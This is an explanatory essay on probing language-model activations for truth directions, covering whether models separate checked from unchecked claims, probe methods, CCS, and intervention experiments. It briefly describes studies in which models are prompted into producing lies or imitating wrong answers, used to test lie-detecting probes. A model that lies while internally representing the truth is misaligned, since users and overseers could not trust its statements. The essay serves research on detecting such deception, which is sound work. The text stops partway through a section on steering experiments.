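# Internal truth representations in language models as evidence that they separate checked from unchecked claims

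## The question: can a learner from text tell which claims were checked?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. An internal truth representation is a pattern in a model's activity that differs between true and false statements. Since 2022, several research groups have reported that a very simple statistical tool can often detect from this activity whether the statement a model is processing is true. This was unexpected because nobody tells a model during the main part of its training which sentences are true.

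The results bear on whether a learner that has only text can tell which of its claims somebody checked. A checked claim is one that somebody tested against the world before writing it down, by measuring, looking, working out a proof or consulting a record. An unchecked claim is one that nobody tested first, though it may still be true. Language models learn from text that contains both. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statement from the CDC, the US public health agency, that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe. The same body of text contains a claim from the conspiracy site InfoWars that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in the training data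 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

### What a language model computes

A model first splits a passage into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the", which makes five tokens. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 60 in the model that paper studied. Each layer computes a new list for each token, called an activation, from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The activation at "plays" can therefore draw on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for". The model uses the last layer's activation at the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token. In this example, "Angels", Trout's baseball team, should get a high probability.

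Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually follows, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what its layers compute, to reduce the penalty. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

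A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. To train one for truth, they collect statements they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activation at one layer, usually for the last token. They use the last token because only its activation can reflect the whole statement. In "The earth is round", for example, the activation at "The" can't be affected by "round". They then train the classifier to separate true statements from false ones using only these activations, without changing the model's parameters. If the probe also classifies new statements correctly, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth, at least for statements of that kind.

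### The sceptical argument

One argument that a model cannot separate checked claims from unchecked ones starts from the fact that the description of pretraining does not mention truth.

1. Pretraining text contains checked and unchecked claims, often in the same grammatical form and the same tone.
2. The penalty depends only on which token came next. A model therefore lowers it by reproducing unchecked claims as faithfully as checked ones, wherever the text contains them.
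3. No label in the text records which claims somebody tested.
4. The model has no other access to the world. It cannot go and look.
5. So the model cannot tell which claims somebody checked.

Few people have made exactly this argument. The best-known similar arguments are about subjects such as meaning, belief or scientific discovery. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) probably comes closest. Shanahan compares three prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". A reader sees a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme, but at the level of producing a likely continuation, the model does the same thing each time. Shanahan concludes that the model's internal mechanisms,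 whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of what it predicts. His reason is step 4 of the argument, that the model has no outside reality to compare its words with.

In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the reading that models cannot have beliefs because they are merely next-token predictors, and he regrets some sentences that invited it. He explains that he is concerned with when the word "belief" fits. He is content to say that a bare model encodes knowledge, and he thinks talk of belief becomes more apt as a system gains sight, tools and perhaps a body, so that it could, for instance, go over to a pot and check whether it is full of water. Experiments with probes could refute his earlier sentence about internal mechanisms if it is a claim about what happens inside a model, but not if it is advice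 about which words to use.

Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contains only the forms, so a model strings forms together "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". A system with no access to what a sentence means presumably cannot tell whether it is true either, though they do not discuss which claims somebody checked. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 philosophy article, applies Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit to models, arguing that they are "indifferent to the truth of their outputs". A model could fit that description even if its activations separated true from false perfectly, as long as the difference did not affect what it wrote.

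Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made the point about feedback before language models of this kind existed. In his essay *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argued that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. He was criticizing hand-built databases, whose makers could enter "Birds have wings" but gave the database no way to check whether birds do. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he made the same complaint about language models: "There's no ground truth". He thinks a model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. In a paper he co-wrote that year, quoted in the TechTalks article *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), he warns that an agent without grounding in real-world feedback becomes "an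 echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Patel objected that a model trained on next-token prediction does predict what comes next, and is corrected when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds. Patel seems right that pretraining has a kind of ground truth, the token that came next. But this is a truth about text, and the model can learn about the world from it only to the extent that the text matches the world.

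Sutton limits his complaint to ordinary generative AI, which he said in 2026 lacks evaluation, as The Decoder reported in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He says systems that add a proof checker, program tests or rewards do have it, and he counts AlphaProof and Claude Code among those capable of true discovery. The sceptical argument is therefore about what a model can get from text alone, which for today's systems mainly means pretraining.

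### Why the conclusion does not follow

Steps 1 to 4 are mostly right about pretraining. The trouble is in the move to step 5.

A model might learn to tell checked claims from unchecked ones even if its training text doesn't label them. Pretraining text doesn't label nouns and verbs either, yet models learn whether a word is serving as a noun or a verb, as Downes, Forber and Grzankowski point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). They add that "number cruncher" is also an accurate description of a model, and that the reasons for moving up from that description to "next-token predictor" are also reasons for going somewhat further.

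Levinstein and Herrmann argue that Shanahan and Bender's group mistake the goal of a system for a limit on the means it can use. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still has beliefs about the firms she invests in, because she uses those beliefs to get the returns. Likewise, keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict tokens. For example, in a newspaper article on the fiftieth anniversary of the Golden Gate Bridge, a model that represents the right opening year, 1937, will give a high probability to 1987 as the date of the celebrations. A model that represents a wrong year will predict that date less accurately and do worse on every other text whose details depend on when the bridge opened.

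This establishes only that truth-tracking could arise, as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge. They cite models from evolutionary theory in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, or in which having no beliefs does better, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical. Language models also face pressure in the other direction, because predicting the next sentence on InfoWars requires predicting the false claim. Pretraining would then reward a model for representing both what is true and which sources say otherwise, in proportions that depend on the text.

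A claim can also be true without having been checked. A model that has the right year is penalized less on the anniversary article, whether or not anybody ever looked the year up. For checking itself to matter, it would have to leave traces in the text, such as a description of the method, a margin of error or a dated entry in a register, and those traces would have to help predict what comes next. Perhaps they do, but the reply alone only gives a reason to think a model learns which claims are true.

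### Four properties that usually travel together

A signal inside a model might track whether a claim is true, whether it was checked, whether most people or most texts that mention the matter agree with it, or whether it appears in wording and a setting typical of someone whose statements are usually right. All four hold for "Paris is the capital of France", so distinguishing them requires more unusual examples.

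| Statement | True | Checked | Commonly believed | Reliable-sounding speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An even number of people sneezed in Paris on 3 May 1911. (Or: an odd number did.) | One version is | No | No | No |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | No | No | Yes | Often |
| Neutrinos sent from CERN to Gran Sasso in 2011 outran light. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
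| The drug cut deaths by 12% (95% confidence interval: 15% to 20%). | No | No | No | Yes |

Nobody counted the sneezes, but one of the two versions must be true. The claim about the Great Wall was in print decades before anyone had been to the Moon to look. The neutrino claim shows that checking can go wrong. Physicists measured the travel time carefully, but a faulty cable connection had upset their timing. The drug result was made up for the table. This is clear from the numbers, because an estimate of 12% cannot lie outside its own interval.

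A claim can be true without having been checked, because checking depends on how the writer arrived at it. One writer may copy a mountain's height from a survey while another guesses it correctly. Their sentences can be identical, even though only the first writer's claim was checked. A probe applied to bare sentences has no information about how the writer arrived at each claim, apart from whatever the model has retained about the matter from other texts.

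Truth is also distinct from what the model has retained. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a statement φ as true for a model if the model's knowledge K supports it strongly enough, meaning that P(φ | K) reaches some threshold. It counts φ as false if K gives enough support to its negation, and as neither if K supports neither side. Both sneezing statements count as neither under this scheme, although one of them is true.

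The lists of simple facts that researchers use for probes contain few cases like those in the table. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe could score very well on such a list by detecting whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" or "accepted by the scientific community". One widely shared set of scientific facts, they found, includes the sentence that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If such a sentence is labelled "true", a probe that tracks textbook claims will score better on it than one that tracks truth.

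### Three strengths of the claim

Saying that a model separates true claims from false ones, or checked claims from unchecked ones, could mean three things. The information may be present in the model's activations, so that a probe can read it out. The model may use the information when it writes, so that its output would change if the information changed. Or the information may affect learning, so that the model learns less from a text whose claims are false or untested than from one whose claims somebody checked. The sceptical argument is that none of the three is true, and probe results directly test only the first.

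Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate how a system can contain information without using it. A man forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what his uncle, who is reliably wrong, tells him. The forecasts are accurate and all their information comes from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them, since he keeps buying shares on his own bad advice. Likewise, a probe can get accurate answers from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses it to do its task, and it can get the property wrong.

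The gap also shows up in what models write. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that language models could detect fabricated statistics presented in isolation. But when the same models had to combine several sources into one estimate, they gave about the same number whether the statistics were fabricated or valid, and impossible confidence intervals influenced the estimate as much as sound ones. A source's influence depended on whether it read like competent analysis. The result held for six models from four families, in three professional fields. The study tested sources that a model reads while answering, so it does not settle what happens in training, but it does show that a model can have an ability that makes no difference to how it performs a task.

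Probes give even less direct evidence about how a model learned. Researchers apply them after the model's parameters are fixed, and quite different training histories could produce the same result. A model might have learned equally from every page and still have activations that separate true from false, for example because the true version of most simple facts also appears more often in the text.

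The training rule doesn't use anything like a truth signal either. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text, and the push on the model's score for that token is proportional to 1 − p. A token given a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and one given 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. So if information about truth leads the model to give a false claim a low probability, the immediate effect of training on that claim is a stronger push towards it. Training could still end with the opposite result if the model came to store the claim as something found on a certain sort of website instead of as a fact about vaccines. Finding out requires training models on reliable and unreliable texts and comparing what they absorb from each.

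## How a truth direction is read from activations

Most of the evidence concerns the most modest of these claims, that a model's activations contain information about truth. To test it, researchers write true and false statements, run them through a model, and record the activation at some layer at the end of each statement. They then fit a probe to these activations and test it on statements of another kind. Every step involves a choice that can make the result look better than it is, and much of the later research is an attempt to correct such choices in earlier studies.

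### Writing the statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made their own list of true and false sentences for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* because they could not find a suitable one. It has 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they wrote true sentences from the rows of a table of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by using a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They had ChatGPT write the scientific facts and their opposites, then had two people check these and removed the 48 that either person questioned.

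The wording of a list like this can reveal which sentences are true. Suppose the list includes many Chinese cities, and the false sentences use countries drawn evenly from the whole world. Then most sentences ending in "China" will be true, and a probe could do well just by detecting that word. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, avoided this by using each country in the false sentences about as often as it appears in the true ones. Their other lists include 354 sentences about Spanish vocabulary, such as the false sentence "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (it means "chair"), and 1,980 comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They used facts that the models had very likely learned, because they were studying how a model represents truth, not how much it has learned.

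*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how well wording alone predicts which statements in such lists are true. A classifier that used only the words, with no access to a language model, did about as well as guessing on most of the lists. So a probe that does well on them is probably using information the model added.

### Choosing the token and the layer

Probes normally use the activation of the last token, which can be either the last word or the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

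*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured how a final full stop affects a probe's results, using pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It reports the AUC, which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both sentences end with a full stop, the model starts from the same list of numbers at that position, so a probe applied there before the first layer gets exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the AUC before the first layer averaged 0.534 across six models, and this small excess over chance comes entirely from the identity of the words.

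The choice of layer usually matters more. Azaria and Mitchell expected early layers to carry low-level features and the last layers to be mainly about the next token, so they tried five layers from the middle to the end of two 32-layer Meta models. In LLaMA2-7b, average accuracy was 83% at layer 16 but 71% at the last layer. In OPT-6.7b, layer 20 did best, with 71%. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) got their best results between 56% and 70% of the way through each of five models.

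No single layer suits every kind of statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe at every layer of two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe could separate true from false sentences about cities almost perfectly from layer 4. Sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" needed much later layers, presumably because the model has to work out the answer first. The early probes also detect truth less well than their results on cities suggest, because their classifications reverse when a sentence contains "not".

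Trying many layers and reporting the best one also inflates the score. To measure this effect, Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels "true" and "false" within pairs and repeated the whole search, including the choice of layer. The AUC still averaged 0.588 with the swapped labels. The real labels gave 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, so the search explains only a small part of that result.

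### Fitting a probe with labels

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe has a list of weights of the same length, θ. It multiplies each number in the activation h by the corresponding weight, adds up the products to get θ·h, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The constant b shifts the threshold, and researchers often drop it after subtracting the average activation from every h. The truth direction is θ, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

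Logistic regression chooses θ and b using the same kind of penalty as pretraining. Each statement has a label y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the training program minimizes the sum over all statements of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one, where p is the predicted probability that the statement is true. The method assumes that the labels are correct and that a flat boundary can separate the two classes reasonably well. If another direction separates the training statements better than the one along which the model represents truth, the method may find that direction instead.

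Marks and Tegmark point out that this can happen when the model represents another feature along an overlapping direction. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Truth raises the first number by 1, and falsehood lowers it by 1. The model also represents whether a city is in Asia by adding 3 to both numbers if it is and subtracting 3 from both if it isn't.

| Statement | First number | Second number | First minus second |
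|---|---|---|---|
| True, city in Asia | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| True, city elsewhere | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| False, city in Asia | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| False, city elsewhere | −4 | −3 | −1 |

Truth affects only the first number, but sorting by that number would put a false statement about an Asian city (2) above a true statement about a city elsewhere (−2). Logistic regression will use the first number minus the second, which separates all four cases perfectly. This classifies the statements better, but it is misleading about where the model represents truth, because it gives equal weight to the second number, which truth doesn't affect.

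The mass-mean probe involves no fitting. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ₊, and subtracts the average activation of the false ones, μ₋:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋, p = σ(θ·h)

In the example, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ is (2, 0), which points exactly in the direction of truth. The Asian feature cancels out because Asian cities are equally common among the true and false statements. If they were more common among the true ones, θ would also include some of that feature, so the method needs a list balanced for such features.

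As a classifier, this θ gets two of the four cases wrong. When the test statements come from the same list as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark therefore add a correction:

p = σ(θ·Σ⁻¹h)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together among the true statements and among the false ones. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. In the example, the corrected direction is almost exactly the first number minus the second, after a little random noise is added so that Σ has an inverse. Marks and Tegmark prove that if the true and the false activations both follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the corrected probe has the direction that logistic regression would find given unlimited data. The mass-mean method has the advantage of keeping θ as a separate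 guess about how the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark leave the correction out on other lists, where the remaining features may vary differently.

### Finding a direction without labels

Logistic regression and mass-mean probes both need statements already labeled true or false, which is a drawback if the aim is to find out what a model knows in cases people can't check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

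It starts from a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". One of them must be right, though the method has no information about which. Their activations differ for two reasons: one version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". They then fit a linear probe that minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

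consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything meets this condition, so the confidence term is needed to rule it out.

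Neither term determines which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one, so the evaluation uses one bit of information from the labels, and even a useless probe scores at least 50%. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) compares CCS with randomly weighted probes, which give a more realistic baseline.

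CCS assumes that few features of a model other than truth take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss doesn't favor truth over other properties that do. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, f(q), such as whether it contains the letter k. Let the probe output p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q). The consistency term is then [f(q) − f(q)]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. The probe therefore achieves zero loss without tracking truth. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such property, but it does mean that when CCS finds truth, it must be because truth is prominent in the activations.

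The results of Burns and colleagues fit that reading. They also tried a simpler method, taking the difference between the two activations in each pair and finding the direction along which these differences vary most. This was correct 70.1% of the time on average, against 71.2% for CCS. Vicidomini finds a direction in much the same way and shows why it needs no labels. Swapping which sentence in a pair counts as true reverses the difference but doesn't change the line along which the differences vary most. Whoever writes Vicidomini's pairs does need to know the facts, whereas anyone can add "Yes" and "No" to a question without knowing the answer.

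CCS's 71.2% accuracy is an average over ten datasets and five models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5 and UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues left out a sixth model, T0, because it had trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers, meaning the ones they gave the higher probability after a correction for any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS did a little better than the models' own answers but left much of the available information unused. Several of the datasets ask whether a review is positive or what topic a text is about. A model can answer those questions from the text in front of it, so these datasets are weaker evidence about facts it has to remember.

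Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to try to make models imitate the errors. In UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. The result therefore may not show that the model represented the right answers while imitating wrong ones.

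### Testing on statements of another kind

A probe's score on its own training statements is very weak evidence that it has found a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 sentences about cities, each represented by 4,096 activation values. With more values per sentence than sentences, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones. New sentences from the same template are a better test, but the probe could still rely on a cue other than truth that they share with the training sentences. Testing on sentences with a different topic or form is more informative.

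Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy for LLaMA2-7b averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. They suspect that the model's training text had more about cities than about elements. They also asked OPT-6.7b to judge the sentences itself, after showing it a few labelled examples. It got 54% right, against 71% for their classifier. Because the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, these results show that the information is present but not that it lies along a single direction. The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, getting between 56% and 64% right depending on the layer. Raising the threshold for calling a sentence true increased accuracy at the best layer to 71%. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses the method, applying it to multiple-choice questions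 by scoring each option and picking the highest.

Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They first found the two directions along which the activations varied most, without using the true/false labels, and plotted the activations along them. In the 13B and 70B models, the true and false statements within a list visibly separated. The difference between true and false was therefore one of the largest in the activations, at least in lists whose sentences were otherwise very similar.

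The direction separating true from false statements was not always the same across lists. In the 13B model, it was reversed between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified only 7% of the "smaller than" statements correctly, far worse than guessing. In the 70B model, the two lists shared a direction in the plot, but accuracy on the same test was still only 55%.

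Training a probe on statements together with their opposites helps keep it from relying on features that only sometimes go with truth. For example, the feature "these two names belong together" goes with truth in "The city of Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "The city of Paris is not in France", so it tends to cancel out in a list that has both kinds. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together, using logistic regression, mass-mean probes and CCS. With each method, the probes classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in both the 13B and 70B models. In another test, they trained probes on sentences about cities, with and without "not", and tested them on negated sentences about Spanish words. Accuracy was 96% in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model. *How High Is 0.6?* reports 50% accuracy for a classifier that had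 only the wording.

Comparisons between numbers and translations from Spanish have little in common except that some are true and some are false. A probe trained on one would probably not work on the other unless truth, or something that closely accompanies it, affected the activations in a similar way in both. Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes were not just tracking how probable a text is, and found that shifting activations along the direction changed the model's answers. For facts this simple, Shanahan's earlier claim that a model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth looks wrong, if it is about what happens inside a model.

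Poulis and colleagues found similar transfer in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUC of 0.96 at layer 25 across plain sentences about cities, negated sentences, and sentences that joined two facts with "and". When the prompt also asked the model to assess the statement, the average rose to 1.0 (rounded).

### One direction or several

Several groups have since asked whether a single direction is enough. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, concluded that two are needed. Let t_A be the average difference between true and false affirmative statements, and t_N the same difference for statements with "not". If truth had one direction, t_A and t_N would point the same way, but they don't. They can be split into a shared part and an opposed part:

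t_G ∝ t_A + t_N, t_P ∝ t_A − t_N

Bürger and colleagues found two directions in the activations of LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. One, t_G, separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other, t_P, places true affirmative statements on the same side as false negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, which explains why it can fail on negated ones.

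Bürger's group then built a classifier that estimates both directions from simple statements and uses t_G to judge truth. According to an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier was correct on 94% of simple statements. They also tested it on 52 scenarios in which a model itself produces a lie, for example after receiving some preliminary context, and it reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. This result is impressive because the lies differ greatly from the training sentences, though 52 scenarios is a small sample. In the discussion of that summary, the group accepted that t_G could be a combination of several features that happen to occur together in the texts they tried.

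The second direction may also be less fundamental than it seemed. Poulis and colleagues measured both directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. On this evidence, the two-dimensional pattern is an intermediate stage in the model's computation of whether a statement is true.

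Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that probes did badly on new material because their training data lacked variety. (The hyperplane is the flat boundary between activations that a probe classifies as true and those it classifies as false.) They first trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new questions from the same set but averaged 54% on eight other datasets.

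They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, trained on 14 kinds and tested on the other three, which were short factual questions, summaries and story endings. The mass-mean probe averaged 70% in LLaMA2-7b-chat, compared with 65% when the model judged the answers itself. The probe averaged 74% in LLaMA2-13b-chat and 77% in Mistral-7b. Adding more kinds of task improved the results, but adding more examples hardly did, and ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. This suggests that much of the narrowness of earlier probes came from their training data. Still, 70% is well below the 95% that Marks and Tegmark got with simple sentences. Some of the probe's accuracy may also reflect style, because many of the datasets paired their own correct answers with false ones written by GPT-4-turbo.

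Armstrong and colleagues needed only fifty labelled questions. For each one they take the activation after the correct answer and subtract the average activation after the wrong answers:

d = h(Q, A⁺) − average of h(Q, w) over the wrong answers w

The direction is the average of d over the fifty questions. For a new question, the model's best answer is the one whose activation lies furthest along this direction. This method is close to a mass-mean probe, except that it only compares answers to the same question, so the subject of the question cancels out.

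The comparison with wrong answers was essential. Subtracting the activation for a question with no answer instead gave a direction that mostly captured the presence of an answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, that direction got 28% right in Gemma-2-2B, barely better than guessing among four options. The direction computed with wrong answers got 67%, and choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability got 44%.

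Across five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the models' own probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks. On TruthfulQA it scored between 72% and 81%, compared with 29% to 40% for those probabilities. The TruthfulQA scores call for some caution because Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe did badly elsewhere. The directions that Armstrong and colleagues found for science questions and for TruthfulQA were also nearly at right angles in two of the three models they compared, so the directions had little in common. When the method judged single answers as right or wrong, without alternatives to compare, its AUC was only 0.69, against 0.58 for the model's probabilities.

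A single direction seems to separate true from false statements better when the model knows the facts involved. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, Vicidomini's single axis had an AUC of 0.94 and a full logistic regression probe had 0.99. On 250 pairs about more obscure facts, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.85. The model correctly completed only about a third of a sample of those obscure facts.

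All these studies used models whose activations the researchers could inspect, but outsiders generally can't inspect those of commercial chatbots. The largest model in the transfer experiments was LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, and the 2026 studies by Poulis and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better in larger LLaMA-2 models, and Liu and colleagues found a smaller improvement from 7 to 13 billion parameters. These results give some reason to expect truth directions in much larger models too, but none of the experiments tested such models.

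## Whether the model uses the direction

A probe that works on new kinds of statements shows that a model's activations carry information about truth, but the later layers might not use that information. A probe is trained only to be accurate, so it will use anything in the activations that helps, as the forecaster in Levinstein and Herrmann's example uses his uncle's bad advice. To find out whether a model's output depends on what a truth probe detects, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes to match.

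### What would count as use

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) works out what an experiment must show for each of her three conditions: information, use and possible misrepresentation.

Information is the easiest to establish. Let Z be whether a statement is true and h its activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

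where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once h is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss on new statements proves that the information is there. If half the statements are true, H(Z) is about 0.69. A probe with an average loss of 0.20 then shows that h carries at least 0.49 of that. Truth directions meet this condition for simple facts.

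Testing whether a model uses a direction requires an intervention. The experimenter removes the information about one property from the activation, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing the information about singular and plural makes "is" and "are" equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time, the intervention has disturbed something else. For truth, the model should get worse at separating true from false statements while its grammar and subject matter stay the same. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information, so Harding asks that the removal work against every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She treats this as an ideal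 that real experiments approximate.

The third condition is that the activation can be wrong about the property. If the activation for a false statement lies on the "true" side, the later layers should treat the statement as true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this condition, on the grounds that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain anything. It is still a useful test for truth directions, because it predicts that moving a misplaced activation to the correct side will fix some of the model's mistakes.

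### Swapping activations

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether a model labels a statement true or false. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples, that Tokyo is in Japan (TRUE) and that Hanoi is in Poland (FALSE), followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada, which the model had to label. They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the claim true, and saved the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, using a technique called patching. In each run, they replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the one saved from the Toronto prompt and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).

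Swapping activations changed the verdict at three places. The first was the city's name, presumably because the swap changed which city the later layers were working with. The second was the end of the prompt, where the activations already contain the answer and give words like "TRUE" when passed straight to the model's output step. The third was the end of the statement, at its last word and the full stop. Marks and Tegmark suspected that these activations record whether the whole statement is true. Swapping alone can't confirm this, because it replaces the whole activation, including anything that differs between Chicago and Toronto for other reasons.

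### Adding and subtracting the direction

Marks and Tegmark's next experiment changed the same activations, but only along a probe's direction, θ. They scaled θ so that adding it to the average false statement raised the probe's score to that of the average true one. The prompts again had two labelled examples and a third statement to label, this time about Spanish words. They added θ when the third statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true. Most of the directions came from lists of statements about cities or numbers, so a direction that captured only something about geography had no obvious reason to change how the model labelled statements about Spanish words.

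Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Write PD⁺ for its value on true statements, PD⁻ for its value on false ones, and PD⁻\* for its value on false ones after adding θ. The normalized indirect effect is

NIE = (PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

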